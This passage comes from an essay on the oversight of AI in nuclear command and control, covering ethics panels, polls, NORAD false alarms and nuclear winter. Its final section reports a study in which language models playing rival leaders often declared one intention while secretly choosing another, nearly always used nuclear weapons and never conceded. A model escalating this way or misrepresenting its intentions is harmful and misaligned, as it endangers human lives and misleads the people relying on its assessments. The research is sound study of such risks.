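Britain also has an advisory body for nuclear research, the Nuclear Research Advisory Council, which advises senior defence officials, including those responsible for warheads. A ministerial statement from April 2026, in UK Parliament's *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* (2026), brought the council closer to those officials by reclassifying it as a committee of the defence ministry. Its members and remit stayed the same, and the government said the changes would strengthen ministerial oversight while preserving independent advice. That may be true, but outsiders would find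 it hard to notice if the council's advice became less frank.

### The ethics panel and its minutes

The Ministry of Defence set up an AI ethics panel in 2021. A senior official usually chairs it, and its members come from the armed forces, universities, industry and civil society. It gives advice but cannot make decisions.

At first the public could see very little of the work of the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel. The ministry refused to publish the panel's minutes or terms of membership, even though independent members repeatedly asked for openness, according to Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023). The report published papers that the group had obtained through a freedom of information request. One panel member told a House of Lords committee that a meeting of an hour and a half "did not even scratch the surface of many issues", and that the panel had so far only received drafts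 and commented on them, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023).

The Lords then recommended that the ministry publish the panel's papers. By April 2024 the ministry had released the minutes of all six earlier meetings and the panel's membership and terms of reference. This was the inquiry's clearest success, and it took less than five months. It was a small concession for the government, since the panel mostly discussed principles and policies rather than secret systems.

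The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) illustrate what such a panel can contribute. In December 2025, members said that people need ways to disagree with a machine. They also warned that software used long before a strike can have an "invisible" influence on the eventual decision, and suggested tracking where AI had informed smaller decisions along the way. They were discussing conventional targeting, and the minutes do not mention nuclear weapons, but the advice would apply equally well to a nuclear planner who receives an assessment partly written by a machine.

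The minutes list who attended but not who said what. This lets members speak more freely, but readers cannot tell whether a warning came from the campaigner on the panel or the executive from BAE Systems, an arms company. The minutes also include details the ministry might have preferred to keep private. The panel had not met since February, the new meeting again lasted 90 minutes, and members asked to meet more often.

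They may not have had the chance. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) reports that the ministry has replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". In that case, the public can follow the new group's work only if the ministry publishes its minutes too.

### What contracts leave out

People without clearances can also use contract notices to find out who supplies a system, what it costs and what it is supposed to do. Drone Wars UK used public information to list 26 British programmes that use AI for warfighting, though the ministry refused to give any details of three of them.

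Outsiders can learn much less from contracts about how well a system works or how people use it. In February 2026 an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 157 people. The Pentagon had not published its investigation more than six months later, but officials spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose findings Drone Wars UK summarises. Under the Pentagon's contracts with the software company Palantir, the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the information fed into Maven, Palantir's targeting system. Yet some staff who used Maven expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. A legislator who read only the contracts would have found that responsibility for checking the data was clearly assigned, and might not have asked whether the staff knew it was theirs.

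This was a conventional strike, and its planners had days rather than minutes. Still, officers who use nuclear warning software could misunderstand what it checks in the same way. An outsider could discover that by interviewing them, without seeing any code.

Contract disputes can reveal terms that would otherwise stay private. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly about the company's refusal to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The limit on autonomous weapons would presumably cover a nuclear launch that no person had approved, though neither limit was specific to nuclear weapons.

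### The cost of saying more and of saying nothing

The United States has already published the kind of information that Britain withholds. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it to analyse large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The United States has the most to protect, so it probably would not have confirmed this if doing so were dangerous. Disclosure might be riskier for Britain because its arsenal is smaller, and an enemy who benefited would not announce it. But British ministers have not explained how a rival could use an equally general statement about AI in British NC3.

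Government silence also has drawbacks, even for people with good access. Lord Houghton had run the armed forces, and his committee had received closed briefings. Yet when discussing the risks of autonomous weapons, he told the Lords that the technical evidence was so varied that members could not wholly escape "a sense of residual ignorance of some killer fact". A committee examining NC3, about which governments say less, would probably feel this more strongly.

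Lord Hamilton gave a smaller example. During the inquiry, newspapers reported that an American AI system had killed its operator in a simulation. The committee asked the United States about it and was told that it had never happened. "That might be true—who knows?" Hamilton said. He contrasted this with airlines, which share information about their accidents so that others can avoid similar ones.

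A secret review leaves the public in Hamilton's position. If officials say that cleared experts examined the subjects of the 2024 fail-safe review and found nothing alarming, outsiders have to trust both the experts and the officials who describe their work. Reviewers could make this easier by publishing a few facts about the review that wouldn't help an enemy fool a sensor, such as whether they saw everything they asked for, whether any of them disagreed, and how many of their earlier recommendations the government had carried out.

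## Whether the public judges nuclear and AI risks well

Legislators, auditors and scientists can learn much about secret systems, but most citizens could contribute only their own judgment. Benedict expects a fully informed public to want a much smaller role for nuclear weapons. Defenders of official control think ordinary people know too little to help. Political scientists have tested parts of both views, mostly by describing an imaginary crisis and asking people what the government should do. Their experiments usually concern the decision to fire, which nobody proposes to give to citizens, so they are only indirect evidence of how citizens would judge warning software.

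### Public support for nuclear strikes

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) surveyed Americans about a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory that the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear missiles. The survey varied the conventional attack's chance of success. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both attacks were equally likely to work, and about half did when the conventional attack was half as likely to work as the nuclear one. The paper concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judges them largely by their military usefulness.

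Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, used a harder case, an invented war with Iran that posed a choice like the one President Truman faced in 1945. Respondents read that a ground invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers, and that a nuclear strike on an Iranian city might end the war but would kill 100,000 civilians. About 60% approved of the strike. In another version, the strike would kill two million civilians, and almost 60% still approved, according to The Harvard Crimson's (2017) report of a talk by Sagan.

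Supporters of participation should worry about this insensitivity to scale as well as the approval itself. Choosing between Settings A and B, the two invented ways of tuning a warning system, means comparing a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing an attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance. People who react the same way to 100,000 deaths and two million might also react the same way to those two odds. But each respondent saw only one death toll, and people usually compare numbers better when they see them side by side, as members of an assembly would.

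Later experiments have found similar support elsewhere. Joshua Schwartz, writing for Lawfare, reports that between 37% and 54% of respondents in the United States and India supported nuclear use in his scenarios, all of which involved targets without nuclear weapons. Respondents were no less supportive when a friendly country launched the strike instead of their own. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked Russians about strikes on NATO countries. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that support stayed stable after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, despite aggressive nuclear rhetoric. It is mildly reassuring that support didn't rise with the propaganda, but the result doesn't suggest that Russian opinion had become a stronger restraint on the Kremlin.

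### Approval in a story and approval in principle

Americans answer a general question very differently. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts surveyed 750 members of the public and 750 serving or former members of the armed forces in July and August 2024 (*Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality*, 2024). In each group, 83% said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live (UMass Amherst, *Americans, Especially Those with Military Training, Want Stronger Nuclear Safeguards*).

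If that 83% and the 60% from the Iran experiment described the same population, at least 43% of people would have to hold both views. The two views are compatible, since a person may want a law against something and still approve of breaking it to save 20,000 soldiers. But a government could cite whichever figure suited it.

Small changes to the Iran story also change the result. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found less support for bombing the city among people reminded of the legal and ethical rules against targeting civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear explosion also reduced support. Both kinds of information resemble the evidence witnesses would give an assembly.

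Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that these experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran their own experiment using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, call the survey evidence impressive but contested, and think the theory behind it is flawed. Even a perfect survey of private opinion could miss a norm that works by limiting what officials dare to propose to one another.

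Given these criticisms, the 60% figure is a poor forecast of how Americans would react to a real war. But the criticisms don't show that the public would reliably restrain a leader, because opinion that changes this easily could shift towards a strike as well as away from one.

### Whether officials are more cautious

The public's poor judgment of these risks is a reason to leave decisions to officials only if officials judge them better. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on US military officers and strategists and on the American public, testing the public both before and after the war in Ukraine began. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew or cared more about the subject gave answers closer to theirs.

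Researchers have also found gaps between the public and politicians in Europe. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, gave British citizens and MPs the same scenario and found that their support for such strikes differed substantially. Smetana and Onderco (2022), in *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*, found that German citizens and members of parliament differed over nuclear use, deterrence, the removal of American nuclear weapons and the prospects for disarmament.

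Logan's result is good evidence for keeping the launch decision away from public opinion. It is weaker evidence about software, because an officer who is slow to recommend a strike may still be too quick to trust a computer's output. Officials' greater caution may also depend partly on public opinion. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use military force when they learned that the public favoured it, because they feared political damage if they refused. They also cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments, which found that elites generally respond to new information in the same direction as the public, even when the two groups start from different positions.

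Many Americans have little trust in the judgment of the person who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026, AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 1,133 adults how much they trusted Donald Trump "to make the right decisions" about the use of nuclear weapons. Of these, 59% answered "only a little" or "not at all", and 27% trusted him a great deal or quite a bit. A similar share, 56%, had little or no trust in his decisions about relations with allies, so most respondents were probably giving their opinion of Trump rather than of the president's sole authority to launch.

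### An automated threat from Russia

Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, first circulated as *Out of the Loop* (2025), compare the public with legislators on automation. British participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically once Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO attack.

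| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher when automated | Higher when automated | About 39% either way |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower when automated | No significant difference | 9 points lower when automated |
| Estimated risk of an accidental launch | 13 points higher when automated | Higher when automated | No significant difference |

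Automation made some people more willing to back down. In the first study, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the threat Putin controlled. Between 42% and 47% still wanted to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that a government might gain bargaining power by automating its forces, but they strongly advise against doing so.

The researchers did not ask whether Britain should automate its own weapons, so neither group's answers show whether they would support that. The difference over accidents is the most relevant to NC3. The public thought a machine more likely to launch by mistake, while the MPs' answers showed no significant difference. Wording doesn't explain this, because the MPs and the second public sample read the same descriptions. However, the MPs saw both versions of the threat, one after the other, and a modest effect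 could easily go undetected in their sample of 117.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that policymakers may have more faith than the public in the tests a government would run before switching on such a system. Shanahan doubts that anyone can test the whole of NC3, so he would probably find the public's suspicion more reasonable. On this question, there is no sign that ordinary people judged worse than their legislators, and they may have judged better.

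### What pollsters ask about military AI

No pollster appears to have asked the public about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The nearest questions concern lethal force in general. For the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults in March whether they agreed that "decisions about using lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. About 75% agreed, 11% disagreed and 14% were not sure.

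The poll also asked whether it should ever be acceptable for AI weapons to choose when to kill someone in war, with no person making the final decision. Only 29% agreed and 57% disagreed. At least 4% of the sample must have agreed both times. Some of them may have wanted humans to decide in all but rare cases, and others may have answered without reading carefully.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its AI prompted a second survey. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 79% of American adults, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans, wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Asked about AI-controlled weapons, 49% supported researching but not deploying them, and 21% supported deploying them.

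In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opposition weakened when respondents were told that another country was building them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). Public pressure might therefore push a government into an arms race as readily as hold it back.

The most detailed survey is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which covers 9,000 people in nine countries, four of them nuclear-armed. In January 2026, the researchers asked how appropriate people found six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to find supply routes, through identifying targets for air strikes or suggesting attack options during combat, to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last use had the least support in every country, but people otherwise drew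 few distinctions between the uses.

Contrary to their expectations, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as risky were slightly more likely to support its military use, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without such a dangerous technology. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Much of what these polls measure may therefore be how people feel about chatbots and war, applied to weapons they have never thought about.

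These answers are convenient for governments. People want a human to make the final decision, which nuclear states already promise, and they object much less to the software that shapes that decision. The teenage jurors who discussed autonomous weapons similarly overlooked the human controller's mistakes. Warning software comes up mainly as a benefit, as in Gallup's finding that many Americans see promise in using AI to detect military threats.

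Specialists worry about the earlier stages as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons and 89% opposed letting AI control NC3 autonomously. Of the 42 who answered a set of nuclear questions, half found AI in NC3 concerning and 21% viewed it positively. Asked for the top risks, 62% chose mistaken or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure.

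No one had included these two risks in a questionnaire, so it would be unfair to conclude that citizens had missed them. The institute also sought out experienced people instead of drawing a random sample, and the 62% figure represents only 26 of 42 people. Still, the comparison suggests what an assembly would most need to hear about.

### How people respond to information

The public starts with little knowledge. In July, YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 Americans which countries have nuclear weapons. Only 77% named their own country, 39% named the United Kingdom and 33% named France. People who know little about a subject tend to adopt other people's views. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *public support for arms control in the third nuclear age*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf argue that opinion on arms control treaties is elastic and follows cues from experts and politicians. In an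 assembly, whoever chose the witnesses would therefore have great influence.

Logan's finding that knowledgeable citizens are less willing to support nuclear use fits Benedict's prediction. The finding doesn't show that teaching people would change their minds, because people who already dislike nuclear weapons may be more likely to read about them.

Kull, Gallagher and colleagues (2019), in *Americans on Nuclear Weapons*, came closer to measuring informed opinion. They complained that the public had played "virtually no role" in nuclear policy. In their survey, a policymaking simulation, 2,264 registered voters read a briefing and arguments from both sides before choosing. According to the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), which helped run the survey, 82% supported extending the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian arsenals, and 87% wanted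 to keep the moratorium on nuclear tests. Majorities of both parties agreed.

More than 80% of participants wanted the United States to keep enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack by threatening retaliation, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation that advised on the survey questions. But a majority favoured eventually phasing out land-based missiles, which the government planned to replace at a cost of more than $88 billion. These views seem consistent, since submarines could still retaliate. The survey had no comparison group that answered without the briefing, so the briefing's effect on these views is unknown.

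Sagan and Valentino have since tested how people respond to hearing both sides of the argument about a strike. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, their research centre at Stanford, describes a 2025 study that paired each message against nuclear use with one in favour. Most of the messages against use lost their effect once people had heard the reply. The exception was the warning that a strike would set a precedent for other countries. Arguments were more likely to change minds if people had not already considered them. The earlier experiments that reminded people only of the law or of the victims may therefore exaggerate the effect of a balanced debate.

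Deliberation involves discussion as well as reading. A deliberative poll questions a random sample of people, brings them together to study and discuss the subject, and then questions them again. In January 2003, about 340 Americans met in Philadelphia for a deliberative poll on foreign policy, and support for foreign aid rose as they learned how small a share of the budget it took. In 2017, South Korea's government asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. At the start, about 37% said yes and more than a third were undecided. After a month of study and a three-day meeting, almost 60% said yes, and the government resumed construction.

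Both cases show that people can change their views a good deal on technical or distant subjects. Neither involved military secrets, and the Korean one concerned electricity. Campaigners who expect deliberation to favour their side should bear in mind that the Koreans moved towards the nuclear option.

### Why a poll is a poor forecast of an assembly

People who have never thought about alarm thresholds will usually still answer a poll question about them. Suppose 60% of a population has a settled view on letting AI merge sensor reports, and 70% of them are against it. The other 40% has no view and picks for or against at random. A poll would show 62% against. If an assembly that mirrored this population studied the subject, and only the people without a view formed one, the final vote could be anywhere from 42% to 82% against.

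An assembly also gives people a different task from a poll. A poll respondent answers alone in seconds and has to pick from the options on offer, while assembly members can ask what "human control" means or reject the question. They can also make mistakes that a poll respondent can't, such as deferring to a confident speaker at their table.

The Iran experiment is therefore weak evidence of what an assembly would recommend on warning software. Its participants were under pressure and could choose only between two ways of killing. An assembly would settle rules years before any crisis, without knowing who might die as a result.

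### An experiment on warning software

Researchers could test whether citizens judge such rules worse than officials do. They would recruit citizens by lot, along with legislators, defence officials and former warning officers, and randomly assign people from each background to one of three groups. The first group would answer questions immediately, the second would read a balanced briefing before answering, and the third would read the same briefing and deliberate for a weekend in groups of ten before answering.

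Everyone would do the same tasks, using invented data:

- Work out how likely an alarm is to be real, given the rates of attacks and false alarms.
- Find faults planted in a plan for a warning system, such as two sensors that depend on the same software, or a screen that gives an officer ten seconds to object.
- Say how bad a mistaken war is compared with a missed attack, and then choose between Settings A and B.
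- Make the same choice later in different words.

The first two tasks have right answers, and although the third does not, people can still contradict themselves on it. For example, if one false alarm in 10,000 leads to a launch, someone who thinks a mistaken war is worse than a missed attack should not choose A. The fourth task would identify people whose choice depends on the wording, as it did in the epidemic experiment that Dahl cites.

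Sample size would be the main difficulty. Researchers need nearly 400 people in each group to reliably detect a ten-point difference, such as 60% of one group and 50% of another finding the shared fault. Members of a discussion group influence one another, so they provide less statistical information than the same number of people answering separately. With modest influence, the study would need about 740 deliberating citizens, so a single assembly of 100 could not answer the question. Few countries could supply enough warning officers for a study this large, so comparing citizens with them would reveal only large differences.

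If deliberating citizens found as many faults as the officials and contradicted themselves no more often, the competence objection would be much weaker for decisions about principles. If citizens still did much worse after deliberating, it would be better to have outside experts look for faults and to ask citizens only which error they fear more. If the two groups did equally well on the first two tasks but chose different settings, their disagreement would be about values, on which Dahl thought officials had no special skill.

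## Whether outside scrutiny has improved nuclear decisions

Governments may not make better decisions after hearing from citizens and outside experts, even if those groups judge nuclear risks well. Nobody can count the nuclear wars that scrutiny has prevented, so testing whether it improves decisions requires more modest measures: fewer false alarms, more time for leaders to decide, and errors found before they cause harm.

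No controlled comparison exists, because researchers cannot give one superpower outside scrutiny and withhold it from an identical one. The most serious alarms are also too rare for a simple before-and-after count to show whether scrutiny helped. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that US commanders held four threat assessment conferences, the second of three levels of alarm, between January 1979 and June 1980. A drop to two in the next 18 months would have been weak evidence of improvement, since chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in four even if the average stayed at four.

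The alternative is to trace particular decisions and ask what besides outside scrutiny could explain them. In the grades below, strong evidence means that outsiders found something officials had missed and officials acted because of it. Moderate evidence means that outsiders probably contributed, but other causes may have been enough to produce the decision. Weak evidence means that little changed, or that the change would have happened anyway.

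### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, software made a simulated Soviet attack appear on the live displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning centre. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, includes an account by Robert Gates, a former White House official. Gates wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from telephoning President Jimmy Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no attack.

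In June 1980 a 46-cent circuit failed in NORAD's communications equipment. The fault randomly inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have shown zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines on 3 June and again on 6 June, when engineers reproduced the fault while looking for its cause. Officers soon realised the data was false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

Insiders already knew that the system was in trouble. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress, recounts that NORAD's commander had asked the Air Force three times to move the managers of the computer programme closer to the warning centre. NORAD had also protested about having to use standard military computers that did not suit its work. In 1978, GAO took up both complaints and recommended putting NORAD in charge of buying its computers and exempting it from the requirement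 to use standard ones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1978 | GAO publishes its first recommendations |
| September 1979 | NORAD takes over the remaining contracts, and the Air Force accepts the system despite its deficiencies |
| 9 November 1979 | Test software causes a false alarm |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | The faulty circuit causes two more |
| 12 June 1980 | The Joint Chiefs forbid raising the alert level on computer-generated warnings that sensors have not directly confirmed |
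| 20 June 1980 | The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee requests an investigation |
| 29 September 1980 | A separate centre for testing software starts work |
| 9 October 1980 | Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater report |

The timing limits how much credit the senators can take. The Joint Chiefs' order, recorded in a military history released by the National Security Archive, came eight days before the Senate asked for an investigation. NORAD had also added a screen that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to other command posts. The $16 million test centre, which addressed the cause of the November alarm, opened before the senators published anything.

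GAO has a better claim to have improved decisions. NORAD centralised its management a year after GAO's auditors recommended it, and GAO reported that NORAD made this and later changes in response to its work. But NORAD's commander had wanted much the same thing for years, so the auditors may mainly have helped one group of insiders win an argument with another. That group didn't get everything it wanted, since NORAD was still waiting for the exemption in 1981.

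The outsiders also disagreed with one another. Hart and Goldwater blamed the warning system's obsolete computers on slow federal purchasing rules and wanted to exempt the system from those rules. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the alarms, and blamed divided management and unsuitable equipment. Jack Brooks, the congressman who requested the audit, had an interest in the answer because the purchasing law was named after him, but the auditors had made the same diagnosis before he asked.

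The senators contributed mainly by publishing figures, including the count of routine missile conferences that Clifford Johnson's lawyer later cited in court. Their public report did not mention another false alert, on 28 May 1980, which the public learned of only in 2012, when the National Security Archive released a memo about it. Officials had also misled the press about the November alarm. The New York Times reported that the alarm had not been urgent enough to notify senior officials, but it had woken Brzezinski. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then complained to Carter, partly because he had read that American leaders had not been told about the alarm.

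Later audits were less encouraging. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) told Congress that false events had not stopped and that auditors could find no sign of the quarterly progress reports Congress had recommended. In 1991 GAO found that the Air Force had understated the cost of modernising NORAD's computers by at least $360 million.

This episode is moderate evidence that scrutiny helps. Auditors found that the system was badly managed before it produced its most famous false alarms, though they did not predict the particular faults. Officials made the most urgent repairs themselves, and two major alarms in seven months would have given them enough reason to do so even without outside scrutiny.

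### Computer scientists against launch on warning

Carter's officials also argued about launch on warning. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military adviser, wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack, and that missiles fired in reply would hit empty Soviet silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called the policy "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. Both criticisms appear in documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). The Pentagon kept the option as a deterrent.

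Computer scientists in California founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which backed Johnson's lawsuit, in the early 1980s. Its members argued publicly that testers find only the faults they think to look for, so a large program can still fail in circumstances nobody imagined. Alan Borning developed the argument in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), using the NORAD alarms as evidence.

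The group gave a general explanation for failures that officials tended to blame on a cheap circuit or a careless operator. But the launch-on-warning policy remained in place. A directive that President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 said the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners uncertain about it. George W. Bush criticised the high alert level as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture as president. The evidence that outside scrutiny improved decisions about launch on warning is therefore weak.

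The computer scientists had more effect on missile defence. In 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined a Pentagon panel on the computing it would need. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

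Parnas argued that programmers could not know in advance what the attacking missiles and decoys would look like, that engineers could never test the whole system under realistic conditions, and that a battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. He did not expect AI to solve these problems, because its rules of thumb often behaved unpredictably in new situations. He accepted that engineers could write very large programs, but thought nobody would have good reason to trust this one the first time it was needed.

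The panel he had left replied that the software was feasible if designers used a looser structure, in which parts of the system could work without central coordination. It also criticised contractors for designing the weapons first and the software later. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged that the system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically in its first real battle.

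Congress cut the administration's budget requests and the programme shrank, but cost, doubts about the weapons themselves and the end of the Cold War could explain both even if Parnas had no influence. His resignation is moderate evidence that a specialist who goes public can expose a serious problem, but only weak evidence that doing so changes the final decision.

### Nuclear winter

For decades, American planners calculated the damage from blast and largely ignored fire, as the sociologist Lynn Eden showed in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). They therefore paid little attention to smoke. In 1982 the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight reaching the ground.

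In 1983, five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated how a nuclear war would affect temperatures. They simulated how much soot would rise from burning cities and forests, how much sunlight it would absorb and how long it would stay in the air. In their main scenario, temperatures in continental interiors fell to between −15°C and −25°C. Sagan described the results in a Sunday newspaper magazine with millions of readers before they appeared in the journal *Science*.

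The first model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds, seasons and the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, though still enough to threaten harvests. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 1991 Sagan also warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across much of Asia, but most of the smoke stayed too low to do so.

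Congress required the Pentagon to respond to the nuclear winter research. In 1985 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, accepted that the effect was possible but concluded that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defense. American nuclear strategy did not change in any obvious way.

The evidence is better on the Soviet side. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that Russian and American scientists' work on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked in 1986, three years after the first nuclear winter study. But Gorbachev said this more than a decade after the events, and he had also had to consider a failing economy, the Chernobyl accident and a willing partner in Reagan.

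Scientists without secret information noticed the possibility of nuclear winter, a catastrophe that military planners had missed for more than 30 years. Their discovery is strong evidence that outsiders can find an important error, but weak evidence that governments act on such findings.

### The freeze

The nuclear freeze movement applied political pressure rather than supplying new facts. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that year voters approved the idea in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but within weeks it voted to fund the new MX missile.

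Neither government adopted a freeze, but Reagan softened his language and began talks on reducing long-range weapons in 1982. One of his national security advisers, Robert McFarlane, later told the historian Lawrence Wittner that the administration had taken the movement seriously as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. His account is unusually direct evidence that the White House felt public pressure, though it doesn't show which decisions the pressure changed.

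The clearest improvement came in 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These included American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Removing them gave Soviet leaders more time to decide.

European and American campaigners can point out that Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, during huge protests in Europe. His defenders reply that NATO deployed the missiles in 1983 despite the protests, and that the deployment gave Moscow a reason to eliminate its own. Both may be right, since the protests could have shaped an offer that Moscow found attractive only after the deployment. Neither argument explains why agreement came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. The freeze campaign is moderate evidence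 that public pressure can bring leaders to negotiate, but weak evidence that it determines what they agree to.

### When outsiders made matters worse

Public alarm has also helped to enlarge arsenals. In 1957 the Gaither Committee, a panel of mostly private citizens, warned President Dwight Eisenhower that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended 600 intercontinental missiles instead of the planned 80. Its conclusions leaked, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

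The missile gap favoured the United States. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the true number was probably four. Kennedy's administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Officials shared the blame for the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead, since Air Force intelligence had produced some of the highest estimates. Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that were the best evidence against the frightening estimates the public had heard, but he kept the photographs secret.

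In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency invited outside experts to challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. One group, under the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its members had access to secret material but were chosen for their more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions. They expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as it had built by then. When they found no evidence of a new way to detect submarines, they suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one secretly. Their findings leaked and strengthened the campaign for higher military spending.

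Team B complicates the case for having outside experts review nuclear AI, because it had the independence, security clearances and mandate to challenge official assumptions that many current proposals ask for. It lacked disagreement among its own members. Nitze was a sound critic of launch on warning, but he also contributed to two of the worst outside estimates, the Gaither report and Team B's.

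Outsiders did better when they examined something others could check, such as a computer contract or the behaviour of smoke, than when they guessed at a rival's hidden weapons and plans. Reviewing a government's own warning software is closer to the checkable work, while estimating how much AI a rival has installed is closer to the guesswork.

### Language models in simulated crises

Outside researchers can also check how commercial language models behave, without needing secret information. In the most widely reported study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to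 all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one.

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but two of these resulted from simulated accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

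GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but did so in every game with a deadline. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much more cautious, and a warning centre always works against a deadline. But Payne attached deadlines to particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the difference. The games also had winners and losers, and some included a warning that an opportunity might never return. These features may encourage aggression, and no human players took the same test.

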